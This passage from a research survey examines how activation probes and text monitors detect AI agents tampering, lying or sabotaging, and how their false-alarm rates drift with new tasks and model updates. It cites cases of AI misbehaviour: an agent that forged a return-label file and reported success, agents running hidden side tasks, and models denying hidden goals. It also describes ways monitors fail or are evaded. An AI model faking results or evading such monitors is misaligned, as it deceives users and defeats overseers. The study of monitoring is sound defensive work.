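| Web agent | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Before looking at these results, Gao had fixed a target of at least 80% detection at both settings. No monitor met it.

The monitor detected 64% of high-stakes inputs with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, far below the 5% it was allowed. Gao had only 69 harmless inputs for calibration, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. More harmless data would probably have allowed a lower threshold and better detection. But at these detection and false-alarm rates, only about 1 in 100 alarms would be correct if the target appeared in 1 in 10,000 inputs.

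The main difficulty in the refusal test, which had 372 harmless units, was that the scores of refusals and harmless units overlapped. Even when Gao dropped the safety margin and set the activation monitor's threshold at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught only 75% of refusals.

#### AgentDojo

Gao ran each AgentDojo case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts raised an alarm, and as a detection if an alarm was raised on any attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker. The same case could count as both.

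A probe that averages activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. At the 5% false-alarm setting, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker at least once. The main activation probe, which reads only the last token, detected two. Part of the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the threshold has to exceed the highest scores from up to ten harmless attempts at the same job. When Gao recalculated with one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 cases at the 5% setting and the combined monitor caught 2 of 14. These counts are too small to support much of a conclusion about which monitor is better, but they show how strongly the result depends on whether the unit is a single attempt or a group of attempts.

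The 10% setting failed for a different reason. The main activation probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. Its threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, so a developer would have expected it to flag about 5%. If the new cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been less than 0.2%. The agent, probe and threshold were the same, but the user tasks were new. Model updates and unfamiliar work can cause further drift.

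The false alarms were also spread very unevenly across tasks. AgentDojo groups its tasks by the kind of tool the agent uses, and at the 5% setting both of the text monitor's false alarms came from the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. The false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. A customer whose agents work mostly in Slack would therefore get false alarms much more often than other customers.

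#### The web agent

On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless task templates. Gao set no threshold because doing so requires at least 59 templates for a 5% false-alarm rate, or 29 for a 10% rate. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, and Gao warns against reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

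The test set alone contained 2,237 scored browser actions, so anyone who treated them as independent could easily overlook the shortage.

#### How far the results go

The tests are small. Zero detections in 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%, and 38 is two fewer than the minimum Gao set in advance. The two tests that Gao planned before seeing any results both used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo covered one type of attack, and the web test covered one program. For the other two tests, Gao had already seen earlier results on the same benchmarks. Gao also didn't measure the cost of reviews or of wrongly blocked actions, so the tests don't show whether any of these monitors would be worth running. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general, and the evidence wouldn't support that conclusion.

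### Where activations improved on text

On high-stakes inputs, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% false-alarm setting. The 95% interval for this gain was 15 to 43 percentage points. On refusals, detection rose from 61% to 72%, while false alarms fell from 4.7% to 2.4%. About a fifth of the refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data, but detection still rose from 62% to 71% on the 762 that had not. On AgentDojo, activations added nothing, and at the 10% setting the text monitor and the combined monitor flagged the same positive cases.

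The gain on high-stakes inputs is harder to interpret because the text monitor used only the words in the input, and a language model reading the same text might have narrowed the gap. Activations clearly offer low overhead. In a separate timing test, recording them added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time and less than 0.1% when it handled eight. The test did not include the time needed to run the probe.

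*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a much larger comparison with a better result for probes. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false, then tested them on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary job and, in half of the runs, also has instructions to complete a hidden side task.

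After each step, they append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No." and then "Yes.", and use the difference between the probe's two scores. Asking a question after each step follows earlier work on deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues in 2025. The model has to process the added text, so the probe no longer relies only on activations the model would have computed anyway.

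The best probe's AUROC was only slightly higher than the best text monitor's, at 98.7% against 97.7%. The difference was much larger at a low false-alarm rate. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B flagged 73% of the steps after the side task had begun, at least 25 percentage points more than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model. Two other probe designs had AUROCs within 5 percentage points of the best one's on the same agent, but flagged only 50% and 22% of these steps. A developer choosing among these probes by AUROC could have picked one that misses nearly three times as many sabotage steps as the best one at a 1% false-alarm rate.

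Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps that they used for testing, so the 1% false-alarm rate is guaranteed on those steps but may not carry over to new tasks. The rate is also per step rather than per run. For Qwen3.5-397B, 1% of 16,896 harmless steps is about 169 false alarms in at most 700 runs. If each fell in a different run, nearly a quarter of the runs would contain one.

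On a second benchmark with longer runs, the general question produced too many false positives, so the researchers switched to "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" To choose this question, a developer must already know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The researchers acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in real deployments.

The text monitors were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the agent's reasoning and commercial providers blocked some requests. For about 5% of harmless steps, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to respond or its provider blocked the request. The researchers gave each of these steps the maximum suspicion score, so no threshold gave this monitor a false-alarm rate of 1%. On another agent, a text monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol flagged slightly more sabotage steps than the best probe did at a 1% false-alarm rate.

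Activations have a clearer advantage when the text alone doesn't show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models trained to pursue different hidden goals and asked both about the same goal. Both gave matching denials, but only one was lying. A probe on the activations separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. This is consistent with Gao's proof that activations add no information for someone who has the complete input, because the proof is about one fixed model and these two models have different weights.

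The results of such probes still depend on the situation in which the model is tested. One model had a hidden goal of steering business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but behaved normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but flagged 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, an audit that tested the model only in conversations with free users would miss the goal, however good the probe was.

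*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a study of 15 models, reports a less favourable result. It compares monitors with the models' own refusals, a useful baseline because they need no probe. Models refuse some harmful prompts and a few harmless ones. The study sets the monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compares how many harmful prompts the monitor flags with how many the model refuses. It concludes that the monitors do no better than the refusals.

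### Deception probes on agents' reports

A deceptive report by an agent is closer to measurement tampering than anything in Gao's tests. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday jobs in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example with a broken file or a message from someone in authority. One agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. It created its own file under the original name, sent that, and reported that it had sent the label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the failure.

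The researchers trained a probe to recognise false statements in such reports and tested it on 37 dishonest runs and 295 others by Google's Gemini. They replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, which shows what can be detected from the transcripts using another model, not what was going on inside Gemini.

| False-alarm rate per harmless turn | Dishonest runs detected |
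|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The false-alarm rates here are per turn, but the detection rates are per run, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 5% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of honest 16-turn runs. The perfect detection rate in the last row might therefore come with false alarms on most honest runs.

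The AUROC shows that the first two rows are better than this. Every missed dishonest run scored below every honest run that raised an alarm, so the AUROC counts each such pair as wrongly ranked. With a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f, both per run, it follows that

(1 − t) · f ≤ 1 − AUROC.

If the AUROC refers to whole runs, as the sample sizes suggest, f can be at most about 3% in the first row and 5% in the second. The false alarms must then be concentrated in a few runs, since independent alarms would have affected about 15% of runs in the first row and 28% in the second. In the last row t is 100%, so the inequality does not limit f.

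A false-alarm rate of 5% per run could be tolerable for one model but not for another. In the benchmark, the judge found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs but only 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's. If the probe had 57% detection and 5% false alarms on both models, about 79% of its alarms would be correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17% for GPT-6 Astra. Both deception rates are likely to be much higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt an agent into lying.

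A developer could instead set a deception probe's threshold on ordinary chat, for example at 1% false alarms. Ordinary chat is plentiful and contains little deception, so 299 independent harmless conversations are easy to find. But the resulting guarantee covers only ordinary chat. The probe could flag far more than 1% of cases where an agent honestly reports a failed task or refuses a manager's improper request, because the agent is discussing failure and pressure much as a dishonest one would. Honest runs on the same kinds of task make a more relevant calibration set, although someone has to check that they are honest.

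### Training with very few positive examples

In these tests, researchers could produce examples of bad behavior to train on, but if real tampering is rare, a developer may have only a few confirmed cases and thousands of harmless ones. By an earlier calculation, the probe for evidence of tampering would then have had three positive examples instead of 3,000.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether plentiful negative examples can make up for a shortage of positive ones. They trained some probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and others on the same positives with all the available negatives (1,750 for detecting spam emails and 340 for detecting dishonest answers). They also tested the spam probes on text messages, which were not in the training data. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed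 the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC.

| Test data | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages (unseen) | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
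| Text messages (unseen) | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra harmless examples help when the test cases come from the same source as the training data, but on text messages they slightly reduced detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. With 1 to 10 positives, the AUROC rose while detection fell, so reporting only the AUROC would have made this look like an improvement.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number of positive examples ten or twenty times made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to learn the style of the generated text. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples than probes on smaller ones.

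These results are encouraging, but spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers kept only the emails the model could already classify correctly. They note that a model might struggle to generate varied examples of misbehaviour at the edge of its abilities, and that people might be unable to check those examples. They also probed only one layer of each model. The drop on text messages matters most for a tampering monitor, which has to work on unfamiliar tasks.

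### Reporting detection at 0.1%, 1% and 5%

Researchers who study privacy attacks had the same problem with AUROC. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

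This also happens with real attacks. In one test, a simple attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of images, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no training images. On the 1% of images where it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. The AUROC can miss such failures because it averages the true-positive rate over every false-positive rate. More than half of its value can come from false-positive rates above 50%, at which nobody would use the attack.

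Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and the full ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which make the low rates visible. They prefer this to reporting precision because precision depends on the base rate, which is often unknown. The same argument applies to tampering monitors. A developer who knows the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate can calculate the precision for any base rate.

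Gao found that a probe's alarms can improve while its AUROC falls. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao trained a probe to perform well only at false-alarm rates between 0 and 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method isn't reliable yet, since a version aimed at 5% reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

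An attacker may be satisfied with identifying a few people, but a monitor that catches 0.1% of tampering without any false alarms still misses almost all of it. This is a reason to report detection rates at several false-alarm rates instead of only the lowest. For 100,000 harmless tasks a day, false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% mean 100, 1,000 and 5,000 false alarms. A small team of reviewers might manage 100 a day. The higher rates make more sense in a cascade, where a second model checks the alarms before any person sees them. A developer planning a cascade needs the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, because the second model can't catch tampering that the probe didn't flag.

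Measuring a detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate also takes much more harmless data than most of these studies have. Gao's largest calibration set had 372 independent units, and the AgentDecept test had 295 runs without false statements. Even zero alarms on 300 harmless tasks is only enough to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues have nearly 17,000 harmless steps for one agent, but these come from at most 700 runs of 14 scenarios. A detection rate at 0.1% false alarms is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of independent harmless tasks used.

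## How unfamiliar tasks and model updates change the false-alarm rate

A detector's false-alarm rate depends partly on the harmless work it scores, so the rate can rise even if the detector stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Some of their detectors count an agent's tool calls and other features of its behaviour, some read the text of each step, and one, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. None reads activations, but the results still matter for activation monitors, which also compare a score with a fixed threshold.

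### Ordinary and difficult harmless runs

One detector combines tool-call counts with ten behavioural features, such as run length. Its AUROC is 0.879, and it catches 77% of hijacked runs at a threshold chosen on the training data. The table gives its precision when 2% of runs are hijacked.

| Harmless runs in the mix | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
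| 73% ordinary, 27% difficult | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Difficult only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The mixed set produces about 12 false alarms for every true one. Switching from only ordinary runs to only difficult ones multiplies the false-alarm rate by 3.3, which lowers precision as much as making hijacks 3.3 times rarer would.

AlignmentCheck, which the researchers did not train on either benchmark, varied even more when it used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its judge. It caught 87% of hijacked runs on one benchmark and 88% on the other, but flagged 31% of the harmless runs on the first and only 4% on the second. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 5% on the first benchmark and 32% on the second. The second figure is uncertain because that benchmark has only 392 harmless runs.

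Detectors that look for malicious instructions in text show a similar spread in false-alarm rates. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the ProtectAI v2 detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 67% in another. Its alarms would have stopped 69% of the tasks in the first benchmark. Across the detectors tested, a detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool outputs.

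### Tools the detector has never seen

Abbasi and colleagues also hid the names of some tools at test time, so that the detectors treated those tools as new. The tasks and the threshold stayed the same. When the detectors recognised none of the tools, the combined detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the rate for a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls rose from 4.5% to 74%. At a 2% attack rate, the network's precision had been 24%. With the higher false-alarm rate, it would be below 3% even if the network caught every attack.

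The cause was a gap in the training data. The combined detector represents a run with no familiar tools as a row of zeros. Few training runs produced such a row, and the learnt weights happened to multiply the estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven, whatever the agent had done. The neural network had a special code for unknown tools, but that code never appeared in its training data. When the researchers randomly hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the network's false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were new, and it did no worse on familiar tools.

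An activation probe doesn't have an empty input of this kind, since the model computes activations for every tool name. The closest comparison is a detector that uses a general-purpose language encoder to convert each step's text into numbers. Its false-alarm rate was 0.1% on familiar kinds of work. When the researchers left a whole field out of training, the rate was about 5% for medicine and for coding and 11% for web tasks. For banking and email, the detection rate fell instead, to 35% and 62%. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that, in a Google DeepMind study, standard probes trained on short inputs missed 99% of attacks in long ones.

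### A probe that recognised banners

The choice of harmless cases also affects what a probe seems to have learnt. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a computer-use agent, a model that operates websites from screenshots. They took recorded web tasks, drew a banner with a malicious instruction on one screenshot in each, and trained a probe on the model's activations to recognise the steps with a banner. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and could catch 95% of the banners while raising false alarms on 0.5% of clean screens.

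They then changed only the content of the banner and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish the malicious banner from one containing gibberish, so most of its apparent accuracy may come from detecting any banner with text. Cookie notices and special offers are common on real websites and could trigger false alarms that would not appear in a test on screens without banners.

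The content of the banner may still have some effect. The malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 test tasks, although the researchers used only five different harmless instructions. With 20 tasks, the 95% interval for the gibberish comparison runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so a moderate difference is still possible. The researchers also added these controls after seeing the 0.998 result.

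In this test, every screen with a malicious banner counts as a target, even if the agent would have ignored the instruction. An operator who cares only about agents that obey would consider an alarm in that case false. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) proposes testing activation monitors separately on whether the agent has seen an injected instruction and whether it acts on it.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

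A threshold is set at a quantile of earlier harmless scores, so if harmless scores later rise, the monitor will raise more false alarms than intended. This is one explanation for the excess false alarms in Gao's AgentDojo test, where the user tasks were new.

Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The threshold is then T = μ₀ + zσ₀, with z = 2.33 for a 1% rate. If the mean moves to μ₁ and the standard deviation to σ₁, the new false-alarm rate is

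f′ = 1 − Φ((z − δ) / k),

where δ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ₀ is the shift, k = σ₁ / σ₀ is the change in spread, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table shows what happens to three thresholds.

| Change in harmless scores | Set for 5% | Set for 1% | Set for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean up by half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.48% |
| Mean up by one standard deviation | 26% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
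| Spread up by a fifth | 8.5% | 2.6% | 0.50% |
| Mean down by half a standard deviation | 1.6% | 0.24% | 0.02% |

The same shift in scores multiplies the false-alarm rate by more when the threshold is stricter. A rise of half a standard deviation multiplies a 5% rate by 2.5 and a 0.1% rate by almost five. This is a serious difficulty for tampering monitors, which need strict thresholds because tampering is rare.

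If the scores of harmless and tampered tasks rise by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, because the ranking of the tasks stays the same. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate both rise, as they would if the operator lowered the threshold.

### Updates of the monitored model

Scores on harmless tasks can also shift when the model is updated, even if the tasks stay the same. A probe's weights correspond to particular directions in the model's activations, and further training can change which directions represent the same information.

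In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data.

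Quantization lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of the combinations of probe, layer and update, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. Probes for personal data were the most fragile and probes for refusal the least. Retraining a probe on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the activations still contained the information, but the old probe no longer read it correctly.

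Duan also reports that the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points for harmful requests. This figure applies only if someone resets the threshold after the update, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the old threshold would produce. Each test set had at most 150 harmless cases, so a 1% false-alarm rate amounts to only one or two false alarms.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold for 1% false alarms. They then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next public version of the model. They tested 16 updates and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset. The table shows six of the 18 results.

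| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Detection rate, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base model to chat model | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
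| OLMo 2 7B, last step of chat training | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which an operator would notice. After the update in the last row, the operator would see fewer false alarms, even though the share of harmful prompts that the probe missed rose from 26% to 63%. The AUROC barely changed in either case.

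The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 results and fell by more than half in one. Eight of those 10 were among the nine results for updates that started from base models and used raw text. The other two were among the remaining nine results, most of which compared successive chat models in their normal chat format. Shire and Kim warn that the two groups differ in several ways, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

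They checked the quantile explanation by taking the harmless scores from before the update and adjusting only their mean and spread to match those after it. This reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 new combinations of update and layer. In the 22 combinations where the rate had changed noticeably, the method was that accurate 77% of the time, compared with 41% when they adjusted only the mean.

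Updates can also affect difficult harmless cases more than ordinary ones. Between the two Phi models, false alarms rose by a sixth on the main dataset but more than doubled on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Training a model on safety data may have a similar effect. In one experiment, 25 steps of safety training raised the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after general instruction training. Shire and Kim think the safety training may move harmless prompts towards the probe's "harmful" side, but they have only one training run of each type.

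Monitors that read actions can have the same problem. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that, in harmless sessions, raised an alarm exactly when the agent consulted its memory before sending an email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models habitually do this, so an operator who switched to one of them could get many more false alarms on the same work.

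### Remedies and their price

After an update, the operator can run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choose the threshold again. With 1,000 stored prompts, Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target on average. This takes very little computing and no new labels, but it doesn't restore the detection rate. For the Mistral update in the first row, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update.

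The stored prompts can also show whether the monitor needs a new threshold. A check based on the mean and spread of their scores caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A check based on a fall in AUROC caught 2% of the same cases.

Duan proposes a different repair, in which the developer runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe still works on them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but to count as repaired, a probe only had to recover half the lost AUROC or reach an AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the method. The AUROC stayed high, but the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other, so a developer who realigns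 a probe still has to check its threshold.

Stored prompts can correct for a new model, but they contain no examples of work that customers have only just brought.

#### Refitting on reviewed novelty

Reviewers can stop the detector from flagging an unfamiliar kind of work by checking examples of it and adding the harmless ones to the trusted data. But any tampering they wrongly clear will then also count as normal.

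In the earlier example, nine of the 507 daily alarms were true. If reviewers recognise 90% of tampering, they clear about one tampered task a day along with 498 harmless ones. Tampering then makes up about 0.2% of the newly trusted cases, compared with 0.01% of all work. If reviewers recognise only 55%, like the auditors in the sabotage study, it makes up about 0.8%. The tampered tasks they clear are also the ones that looked most convincing. Once the detector accepts them, similar tampering may no longer raise an alarm for reviewers to check.

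A threshold can also fail if the trusted cases include tampering. If the operator allows 1% of the trusted cases to score above the threshold, and high-scoring tampering makes up 0.8% of the trusted cases, only about 0.2% of the harmless cases can score above it, so the threshold ends up much higher than intended. Shire and Kim found that even a small share of harmful prompts in the stored set can make a probe miss nearly everything it should catch.

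One safeguard is to keep a separate set of known tampering cases and measure detection on it after every refit. Shire and Kim tested a similar check on updates they had manipulated to hide one category of harmful prompts. The check caught all eight updates in which detection of that category had fallen by at least ten percentage points at both the old and the re-set threshold. However, they designed the check after seeing the attacks, and it covers only the categories in the set.

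#### Separate thresholds by type of task

An operator can keep the detector unchanged and set a higher threshold for types of work that normally score high. Each type then needs its own sample of harmless tasks, which a new type won't have yet. Certifying a 1% false-alarm rate takes 299 independent harmless tasks, so twenty types need almost 6,000.

How much detection falls when a developer raises the alarm threshold for novel tasks depends on how tampering and novelty combine to affect the score. Suppose harmless tasks have a mean score of 0 if familiar and 1 if novel, while tampered tasks have a mean of 3 in both cases, all with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless familiar tasks, 9% of harmless novel ones and 75% of tampered ones. Raising the threshold to 3.33 for novel tasks reduces their false-alarm rate to 1%, but detection of tampering in them falls to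 37%. If tampering instead adds 3 to a task's usual score, tampered novel tasks have a mean of 4 and detection stays at 75%. A developer can't tell which case applies without examples of tampering in novel tasks.

#### Holding the flag rate steady

The operator can also move the threshold so that the monitor always flags the same share of traffic. This requires no labels and keeps the number of reviews predictable, but it raises the threshold whenever scores rise, even if they rise because more prompts are harmful. Shire and Kim tried it with traffic in which harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the time of the update. The extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, and on one of the two datasets detection fell to between 21% and 23%, compared with at least 35% when they chose the threshold from harmless prompts alone.

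Tampering, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, would have to become far more common to move the threshold this much, but harmless, unfamiliar runs can easily do so. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs from a new field of work to restore the old alarm rate. The combined detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless runs, and the neural network's detection rate fell to between 12% and 27%. The new threshold limited the number of alarms but couldn't improve the detector's ranking of unfamiliar runs.

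An operator can instead keep the threshold unchanged and review a sample of alarms when the flag rate suddenly rises.

### Chosen shifts and the novelty of real use

In all these experiments, researchers chose what would change. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names at random or held out fields of work that shared no tools with the rest, a more extreme change than most operators would see in a normal week. When they tried a similar test on recorded runs from AgentDojo, they did not consistently find the same changes in the ranking of detectors. Shire and Kim kept the prompts fixed and replaced the model, using open models with at most 9 billion parameters. When a company releases a new model, customers may immediately give it new kinds of work, so the model and its tasks change together.

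In the formula with three groups of tasks, the number of false alarms from novelty depends on n·f₁, where n is the share of tasks that are novel and f₁ is the false-alarm rate on them. Experimenters can measure f₁ only for the kinds of novelty they thought of, and it may be quite different for work that nobody anticipated. They can't measure n, because they decide how many novel cases to include. An operator can estimate n and f₁ only by reviewing a random sample of real traffic.

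## Flag rates of activation probes in production

Anthropic has run an activation probe on a month of real traffic, and Google has built probes into Gemini. These probes are meant to detect users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, not tampering by the model.

Misuse probes are a fairly good guide to how much computing tampering monitors need and how many false alarms they must avoid. A probe needs about the same amount of computing whatever it looks for, and both kinds have to let through an enormous amount of harmless work. The detection rates of misuse probes are a much weaker guide. A user who asks for help with a nerve agent usually mentions the subject in the text, so a second model can find it, and a developer can pay people to attempt such requests and test the probe on them. Tampering is harder to test for because a second model may mistake a deleted test for ordinary maintenance,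 and developers can't commission examples of tampering that overseers fail to recognise.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, especially in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. The version Anthropic described in 2025 refused 0.38% of production queries and increased the computation required by 23%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to reduce both figures.

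Their final system starts with a linear probe, which scores each token as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. When the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange (the prompt and the answer so far) to a second model, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two scores,

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier,

and refuses if the result is too high. Each score is a logit, the logarithm of the estimated odds that the exchange is harmful.

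A probe that scores every token has a thousand chances to raise a false alarm on a thousand-token answer. The researchers therefore train it on the average score of 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so one high-scoring token doesn't make the whole answer look harmful. In production, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

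Another difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token in proportion to exp(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the smoothed score and τ is a constant. Tokens with low scores then hardly count, while a confident alarm in a harmless answer is penalised heavily. In their tests, probes trained without either the smoothing or the weighting let the most attacks through.

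The researchers ran the system in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Shadow deployment normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 final flags, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

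At the 2025 system's rate of 0.38%, there would have been 3,800 flags per million. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design and two intermediate designs, and the probe compares less favorably with those three.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals per million production queries |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 730 |
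| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 500 |

Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the system with the probe. The systems did not all monitor the same model, so the smaller differences may mean little, but the probe clearly needs less computation.

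The saving follows from a short formula. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e, the average cost is

c₁ + e·c₂.

In the system with two classifiers, the small one uses about a third as much compute as the large one and escalates about 10% of the traffic. Average compute is then 0.43·c₂, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so c₁ is close to zero. The researchers estimate that probing every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, average compute falls to 0.055·c₂, about an eighth of what the two classifiers use, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The saving is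 about fortyfold compared with running the single classifier on everything.

### From a flag rate to a false-alarm rate

The 0.05% is a flag rate, so it counts true and false flags together. With a base rate p, a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f, it equals

p·t + (1 − p)·f.

Very different combinations give the same total. The table assumes that the system catches 90% of harmful exchanges.

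| Harmful exchanges per million | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
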